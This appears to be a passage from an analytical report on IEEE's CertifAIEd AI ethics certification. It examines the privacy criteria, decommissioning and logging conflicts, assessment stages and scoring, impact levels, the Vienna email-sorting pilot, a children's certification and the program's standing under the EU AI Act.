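The 0.8 figure comes from a rule of thumb in the US federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, and its legal basis is now uncertain. In 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the federal employment commission's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. According to the National Law Review, the commission planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advised employers to keep monitoring anyway, because liability for disparate impact will continue without the guidelines. A company that justified its threshold only by citing the guidelines would need a better reason, such as the harm a given gap does to applicants.

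### What ethical privacy covers

IEEE extends privacy to the inner sphere of life, including a person's "thought life", and to public identity. It protects the dignity of groups and communities as well as individuals. The privacy group wanted criteria that go beyond the law, partly because legal systems approach privacy so differently. (The specification's legal background is shaky: it lists defamation among the common-law privacy torts, though defamation is normally separate.)

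Much of the suite applies this idea to ordinary management. The organization must explain to each group of stakeholders, in suitable language, how the system operates (G2). It must consider privacy from the first design to disposal, and let staff and outsiders raise concerns (G3). One item of evidence is the absence of procedures or incentives that would hinder such discussion. For example, a bonus for launching on schedule could discourage an engineer from reporting a leak.

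Human oversight (G4) includes comparing the system's intended goals with its actual outcomes. The people in charge need real decision-making power and independence, and the organization must have a policy, with timings, for correcting failures. IEEE recognizes that oversight can itself invade privacy, as when staff read users' conversations to check a chatbot.

End users need information in plain language, accessible to people with impaired sight, to decide whether to use a system (G5). IEEE notes that users may lack a suitable alternative but doesn't require the organization to provide one. G6 requires an ethical profile for privacy, with records showing that privacy features stay at a level acceptable to stakeholders. The table doesn't cover how to determine what stakeholders accept or what to do when they disagree.

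### Inferences and government access

The first inhibitor (G1b) is "overreaching and overfitting". IEEE is concerned about unreasonable inferences from isolated data points and about combining data sets in ways that users would not expect. For instance, a shopping app might infer from one purchase that a customer is pregnant. In machine learning, overfitting usually means that a model has learned accidental details of its training data and performs worse on new data. IEEE uses the word more broadly, to mean reading too much into someone's characteristics.

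The requirements are much milder than the problem warrants. The organization must keep people informed of what its system can infer now and may infer later, and do regular market research to close gaps between what people believe the system can do and what it can actually do. Neither requirement forbids an unreasonable inference. The shopping app could keep inferring that customers are pregnant as long as it told them. The requirements apply to operators, maintainers and regulators but not to developers, who usually decide what a system can infer.

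G2b concerns "authoritarian and compulsory pressures", meaning government demands for access. Each organization needs a public policy on how it deals with governments and law enforcement. If the law prevents it from revealing a demand, it must still be as transparent as it lawfully and safely can. IEEE doesn't require the organization to resist demands or to publish how many it receives.

The third requirement under G2b is the most unusual in the suite. If a vendor sells a system into a "regime" that conflicts with the expectations of the people who provided the data, it must supply a new system trained on "approved user data". For example, if a company trained a facial recognition system on its customers' photos and wanted to sell it to a government that would use it to track dissidents, it would have to train a new system for that government. The new training photos would presumably have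 to come from people who had approved this use, but IEEE doesn't specify who gives the approval.

This respects the people in the training data, whose photos would otherwise support something they never agreed to. It does little for the dissidents, because the new system could track them just as well. The requirement is also hard to enforce. Vendors would need to know what their data providers expected, and someone would have to decide which regimes conflict with those expectations. The only evidence listed for G2b is the organization's posted policy, so an assessor following the list would not see proof that a vendor had retrained anything.

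### Leaks, attacks and randomness

For accidental exposure (G3b), the organization shows its preventive procedures, an incident log and records of notifying the people affected. Level 1 sets no deadline for notifying them.

The requirements on malicious exposure (G4b) are more detailed. The organization must invest in adequate security, including protection against operators' mistakes, and have qualified people to run it. It may pass data only to parties whose security it trusts, and it must encrypt data moving inside and outside the organization.

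The organization must also stop people from using monitoring systems to eavesdrop, because oversight often lets employees see private data. It therefore has to log who opened the monitoring tools, what they looked at, from which location and device, and why. Assessors can test this well by opening a record themselves and checking that the visit appears in the log.

The last inhibitor (G5b), "systemic vulnerability", concerns randomness in learning systems. Results can vary because the training method has a random element, the data vary, or real conditions differ from those in the laboratory. The problem may come and go, and it can appear when someone transfers an algorithm to another system. The organization must anticipate and guard against the resulting errors.

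IEEE doesn't explain how this harms privacy, but it plausibly could in a language model. Such models often choose their words partly at random, so one might reveal a person's address in one answer out of ten thousand. A tester who asked once would probably miss it. The suggested methods include combining several models, tuning, audits, human checks and reference to other data sources. Most of these improve reliability in general, but using other data sources could create the unexpected combinations that G1b warns about. Some randomness protects privacy. Differential privacy, for example, adds calibrated noise so that results reveal little about any one person, and an organization should not remove that noise to satisfy G5b.

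### Decommissioning

G7 covers the end of a system's life, which many privacy policies neglect. Suppliers must give operators step-by-step instructions for turning off and removing the system and all its components. The instructions must reflect what the supplier knows about possible harm from the system's inputs and outputs. Whoever controls the system at the end must follow local law and contracts, paying special attention to anything that counts as personal data in any jurisdiction where the system operates or has users. A company with customers in several countries must therefore consider the broadest definition of personal data among them. The evidence includes a decommissioning policy and logs of the steps taken.

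The operator and maintainer must also ensure that all data inputs and outputs from every stage of the life cycle are deleted. For a system that reads X-rays, the inputs are patients' scans and the outputs may be findings in their medical files. A hospital that retires the software can't delete those records without harming patients and possibly breaking the law. IEEE includes no exception to this very broad requirement, although the duty to follow local law suggests that one must exist.

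The criteria are also unclear about trained models. IEEE's description of the goal mentions inferences, learning and legacy models, and a model is surely a component the operator has to remove. But a successor system may already have learned from the model's outputs, and Level 1 has no requirement to trace or undo that learning.

### Deletion and logging

At least as written, the deletion duty conflicts with IEEE's (2022) transparency criteria, which call for input logs and "indelible" records, and with its accountability criteria, which require that users be able to revisit past interactions. An organization can't delete all the inputs and also keep an indelible log that contains them.

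The deletion duty belongs to the decommissioning goal, so it most naturally applies when the system retires. The organization can keep logs until then, which removes part of the conflict. But people may still need the records afterward. If the bank in the earlier loan example retires its model and deletes everything, an applicant who learns a year later that the model misread their income may have no way to prove it. Investigators looking for bias in past decisions would have the same problem.

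The specifications don't resolve this conflict. Neither the transparency table nor the accountability table mentions deletion or a retention period, and the privacy table has no exception for audit logs. The conflict arises only for an organization that wants certificates in privacy and one of the other areas, and only if its system has at least medium impact, since the deletion duty doesn't apply below that. The lower levels or a sector profile may contain a rule, but an organization working from the published text has to find its own solution.

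The organization could keep the decommissioning log, which need only record the steps taken, and delete the personal data after a fixed period for complaints. It could also anonymize the old decision logs. IEEE mentions anonymization as an option when it introduces the goal, but mentions only deletion in the requirement itself. The organization could instead encrypt the logs and destroy the keys when it retires the system. The records would remain unaltered, but no one, including applicants and auditors, could read them, and an assessor would still have to decide whether this counted as deletion.

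## How an assessment works and what the risk level changes

Early in a CertifAIEd assessment, the applicant and an assessor decide which of the four suites are relevant and how much of each applies. An applicant therefore doesn't have to satisfy all four to earn the mark, and two products can carry the same mark after very different assessments.

### From enquiry to certificate

IEEE's brochure for applicants, *AI Ethics Certification*, divides the process into four stages. In the enquiry stage, an IEEE Authorized Assessor meets the organization to agree on the scope, timeframe, budget and participants. They identify the exact product, service or system and describe its concept of operations, which covers its purpose and how people will use it.

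Ethical profiling comes next. The specifications list risk profiling as the first phase, presumably because they don't count the enquiry. The two sides draw up an "Ethical Risk and Reward Profile" of the values the product affects and its impact on people, society and the environment. This profile determines the impact level and the relevant suites. According to the brochure, both parties agree on its contents. An applicant has an interest in a low rating, so the assessor must be willing to disagree with a client.

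In the assessment stage, the assessor selects the criteria that match the profile, and the organization collects evidence for each one. The assessor explains the requirements and comments on the evidence. The organization then writes a "Case for Ethics", in which it argues that the product meets the applicable criteria.

Finally, an IEEE Authorized Certifier independently reviews the Case for Ethics and writes a detailed report, which may suggest improvements. If the certifier confirms the results, it issues the certificate, grants the mark and adds the organization to a registry.

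The separate certifier is important because an assessor who has spent weeks helping a client improve its file is poorly placed to judge it. IEEE also allows assessors to advise organizations on meeting the criteria, outside a formal assessment. The certifier is the main safeguard, but the brochure describes only a review of documents and related material, with no test of the system.

Neither the brochure nor IEEE's product certification page gives an expiry date for a product's certificate. That is a serious omission, since an update can change an AI system's behavior within weeks. The program does limit how long assessors are authorized, and a certificate that IEEE (2025) issued to a lead assessor authorizes that person for two years.

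### Certified people, assessed products and certified products

IEEE uses the CertifAIEd name for three different things.

| | Professional certification | "Assessed with" listing | Product certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One person's knowledge | One product | One product |
| Who judges | IEEE, through an exam | A licensed lead assessor | An assessor, then a separate certifier |
| Public record | Registry of professionals | Registry of assessed products | Registry of certified products |

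The professional certification is for people with at least a year's experience using AI at work. They take a course and pass an exam, which shows that they understand IEEE's framework but is not evidence about the products they build.

A person who then completes the Master Class can become a lead assessor. The class is a mock assessment in which trainees practice eliciting values, rating risks and customizing requirements. IEEE lists about 180 authorized assessors, a little under half of them lead assessors. They include Hessami, who edited all four suites.

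Under the 2026 licensing program, lead assessors who pay the annual fee can use an "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" logo. After reviewing a product, they submit the assessment to the registry on behalf of the company, which pays $499 a year for the listing. IEEE calls this assessment a "basic review" and says it does not meet the requirements for product certification. None of the published steps involves a certifier, so the logo may reflect only one person's judgment.

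A company can later upgrade to full certification for a one-time fee of $2,999, minus the listing fee. Otherwise the price of product certification depends on size and scope. The two marks are worded so similarly that many customers will probably miss the difference.

### The organization and the product

IEEE certifies the product it assessed, but much of the evidence concerns the company. The assessor looks at the company's responsibility charts, ethics policies, board minutes, staff skills and complaint procedures. Evidence about the product includes design documents, test results, behavior logs, user notices and error records.

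A well-run company with a mediocre model could therefore have much of its file in good order. It can also reuse the organizational part when it submits another product, although the first certificate doesn't cover that product.

IEEE's European site describes product certification as an assessment of "ethics governance" during design and implementation. The tables also cover operation and decommissioning, but they do emphasize governance, meaning how people manage the system.

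### Scoring

In the privacy suite, every goal gets a top-level finding and a score from 1 to 5, as in the accountability example earlier. The scores mean:

- 5: excels baseline requirements
- 4: sustains baseline requirements
- 3: meets baseline requirements
- 2: needs improvement
- 1: does not meet requirements

IEEE allows a pass mark above the usual 3 for elements that pose a particularly strong risk or are mission-critical, but the privacy table lists no such elements. IEEE also allows each requirement to have its own units and benchmark, which makes sense for measures such as the time needed to stop a system.

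In the bias suite, by contrast, only the governance goal has a top-level finding, which is a strict pass or fail. The goal on moving a system to a new context has a scale of 0 (nonconformance), 1 (partial conformance) and 2 (conformance). IEEE doesn't specify whether a 1 is enough to pass. If it is, a company could pass after retuning its system for a new country without repeating all the tests.

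Level 1 gives no formula for combining scores on the unpublished sublevel goals into one score. If a goal had four sublevel goals and a company scored 5, 5, 1 and 1 on them, the average would be 3, and the company would pass despite failing half of them. If the lowest score counted, it would fail. The top-level finding could prevent an undeserved pass, but only if the assessor considered the two failures critical.

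### The three impact levels

Each specification sets out three levels, which depend on the risk to stakeholders' health, welfare, safety and ethical values:

- Low impact (LI), or "baseline": the smallest set of requirements applies.
- Medium impact (MI), or "compliant": a larger set applies.
- High impact (HI), or "critical": every requirement applies.

Only the high level has a description of the systems that belong in it, and the specifications don't explain how to distinguish low from medium. The description is broad, covering any system with "a likelihood of injury or harm" to well-being, health, safety, security and welfare. A wrongly refused loan or job can harm a person, so the loan model and hiring tool in the earlier examples would probably both be high impact.

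In the Annex B tables, a requirement marked LI applies to every system, one marked MI applies at medium and high impact, and one marked HI applies only at high impact. The table below shows how many goals apply under this interpretation.

| Suite | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Algorithmic bias | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Privacy | 3 | 7, plus part of one | 12 |
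| Total | 12 | 16, plus part of one | 36 |

Taken literally, these numbers make little sense. A company with a low- or medium-impact system would have no requirements to meet for an accountability or bias certificate. For transparency, the lowest-risk system would face the same requirements as the highest-risk one. Only the privacy suite requires more at the medium level than at the low level.

The privacy requirements are oddly distributed across impact levels. At low impact, a company has to keep an ethical profile for privacy, tell people what its system can infer about them and publish a policy on government access. At medium impact, it must also prevent accidental leaks, provide for governance, human oversight and decommissioning, and give outside stakeholders a way to raise concerns. It has to protect against attackers only at high impact. A small shopping app rated low impact would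 need a policy on police requests for customers' addresses but would not have to encrypt the addresses. Data protection law may require security anyway, but the IEEE criteria are supposed to go beyond the law.

The mismatched labels on the governance goals, noted earlier, are further evidence that the labels are unreliable. In three suites every requirement has the same label, which suggests that those groups chose one label for the whole table instead of grading each requirement.

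The unpublished levels could correct much of this if their criteria have labels of their own. IEEE could also change which criteria are mandatory through a profile, which here means a version of a suite adapted to a sector, culture or type of application, not the risk profile of one system. For example, a profile for hospitals could make security mandatory at every level.

### The Vienna pilot

The best-documented assessment is the pilot with Wiener Stadtwerke, the Vienna utilities company. It indicates that assessors don't apply the Level 1 labels literally.

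The system sorts emails for Wien Energie, an energy provider in the group. The company's customer service department receives more than 1,000 emails a day, and an employee used to skim each one and assign it to one of about 15 categories. At just under 30 seconds per email, this took one person a full working day. The company trained a model on several hundred thousand emails that staff had already sorted. A person still reads every email afterward, decides what to do and replies to the customer, so a sorting error would usually cause only a delay.

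A panel of five IEEE experts first heard a detailed explanation of the system, then rated how likely it was, in concrete scenarios, to undermine each of 26 ethical values, including dignity, trust and avoidance of discrimination. The panel put the system in the low-risk class and chose accountability as the most relevant suite. According to slides by Neppel, Schabus and colleagues (2022), in *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*, IEEE led the risk rating, the choice of suite and the evaluation, while the company led the description of the system and the collection of evidence.

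The company had to address 43 criteria, which were only a subset of the accountability suite because of its low rating. Read literally, the Level 1 table requires none at that rating, and it has only 16 requirements even at high impact. Most of the 43 must have come from the unpublished level, where the labels are presumably different. IEEE may also have changed the labels between the pilot in 2021 and publication in 2022. A company with a low rating that planned its budget from the public table could therefore expect no work but have to compile a 150-page file.

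The panel suggested improvements and confirmed that the file justified certification. IEEE SA's account doesn't include the scores or identify any weak areas, so it is hard to judge how strict the panel was. Its author, Schabus, concluded that the process was practical and protected the people affected. Schabus works for the company, so this opinion is informed but not independent.

IEEE's publicity makes the result sound broader than it was. IEEE announced that Vienna was the first city in the world to earn the mark, but the pilot covered one email sorter at a company the city owns. On several IEEE pages, Peter Weinelt, a senior city official, emphasizes data security and data protection when explaining the decision to seek certification, although the panel had applied the accountability suite, not the privacy suite.

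The two trials of September 2019 covered customer emails and sentiment analysis (estimating the attitude expressed in a text). They are known only from the titles of their draft reports, so they provide no evidence of how well the criteria work. The email tool sounds like the Vienna system, whose development also began in 2019, but the title doesn't include the owner's name.

### The certification for children's products

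In October 2026, IEEE announced the first certificate under a newer program, Responsible AI for Children. The certificate went to an education platform from Greece's national center for scientific research, according to IEEE's *Verantwortungsvolle KI für Kinder* (2026).

The program belongs to the CertifAIEd family, but it does not appear to rest on the four suites. The program's brochure, IEEE's *Responsible AI for Children* (2026), names two standards as its basis: IEEE 2089, on age-appropriate design, and IEEE 7000, on ethical concerns in system design. The program also has its own assessment schema, with six areas:

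- governance;
- exploring the context of use;
- analyzing risks and eliciting values;
- specifying the design;
- implementation;
- the later life cycle, from testing to retirement.

The schema overlaps with the four suites on governance, transparency, privacy, monitoring and retirement. It also covers age assurance (checking or estimating a user's age) and features that let users interact as a community, which the four suites don't address at Level 1. The Greek certificate is therefore evidence that IEEE is extending the brand, but it provides almost no information about how the four suites perform. A school choosing software would need to ask which CertifAIEd certificate a product holds.

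### Standing under the EU AI Act

IEEE markets product certification as preparation for the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. ADMIN Magazine quotes IEEE describing it as a check on whether a product "continuously aligns" with legal principles such as those in the Act. "Continuously" is hard to justify because the brochure describes no checks after the certificate is issued.

A CertifAIEd certificate does not establish that a system complies with the Act. The Act presumes that a system meets its requirements if the provider has followed the relevant harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The CertifAIEd criteria suites are not standards of any kind. When the Act requires an outside assessment, the assessor must be a body that a member state has designated, and IEEE authorization does not confer that status.

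CertifAIEd and the EU AI Act also determine risk levels differently. CertifAIEd rates a particular system in its setting, while the Act classifies many systems by intended use. Its high-risk uses include recruitment and assessing creditworthiness, so a system that CertifAIEd rates "low impact" could be high-risk under the Act. The company's assessment file would still be useful, since the Act also requires high-risk systems to have logs, human oversight, risk management and technical documentation.

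### The dispute over voluntary certification

Critics of voluntary certification often object that nobody has to apply. A company with a harmful product can stay away, and a more careful one can submit its safest product. Wiener Stadtwerke had explored several uses of AI and chose an email sorter for the pilot.

IEEE also has a financial incentive to avoid failing many applicants, because fewer companies might then apply. It writes the criteria, trains the assessors, sells the licenses and authorizes the certifiers. *AI Certification*, the 2021 assessment discussed earlier, warned of two common failures: a company can display the mark without following the practices it stands for, or a fully implemented program can still miss its goals. Critics also worry that governments will treat such marks as a reason to delay binding rules.

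Defenders argue that without certification, customers often have only the vendor's word. To be certified, a company must name the people responsible, explain its choices and let outsiders question them. Certification can also cover products that the law barely regulates, such as the Vienna email sorter. IEEE argues that it helps small and mid-size companies, which often lack the ethics expertise of large ones. Companies pay their certifiers, as they do their financial auditors, but a certifier that approves everyone risks making its own mark worthless.

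An assessment can improve a company's practices, as its defenders argue, and the Vienna panel's suggestions are a modest example. The critics have the stronger case about what a customer can conclude from the mark, because the public can't see the scores or most of the criteria. IEEE could address some of their concerns by publishing how many applicants fail and how many certificates it withdraws.

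There also appears to be no independent study of whether certified systems make fewer errors, treat people more fairly or leak less data than similar uncertified ones. The Vienna account doesn't compare the email sorter's performance before and after the assessment. Even a comparison across many companies could mislead, because careful companies are more likely to apply and might have had better systems anyway.
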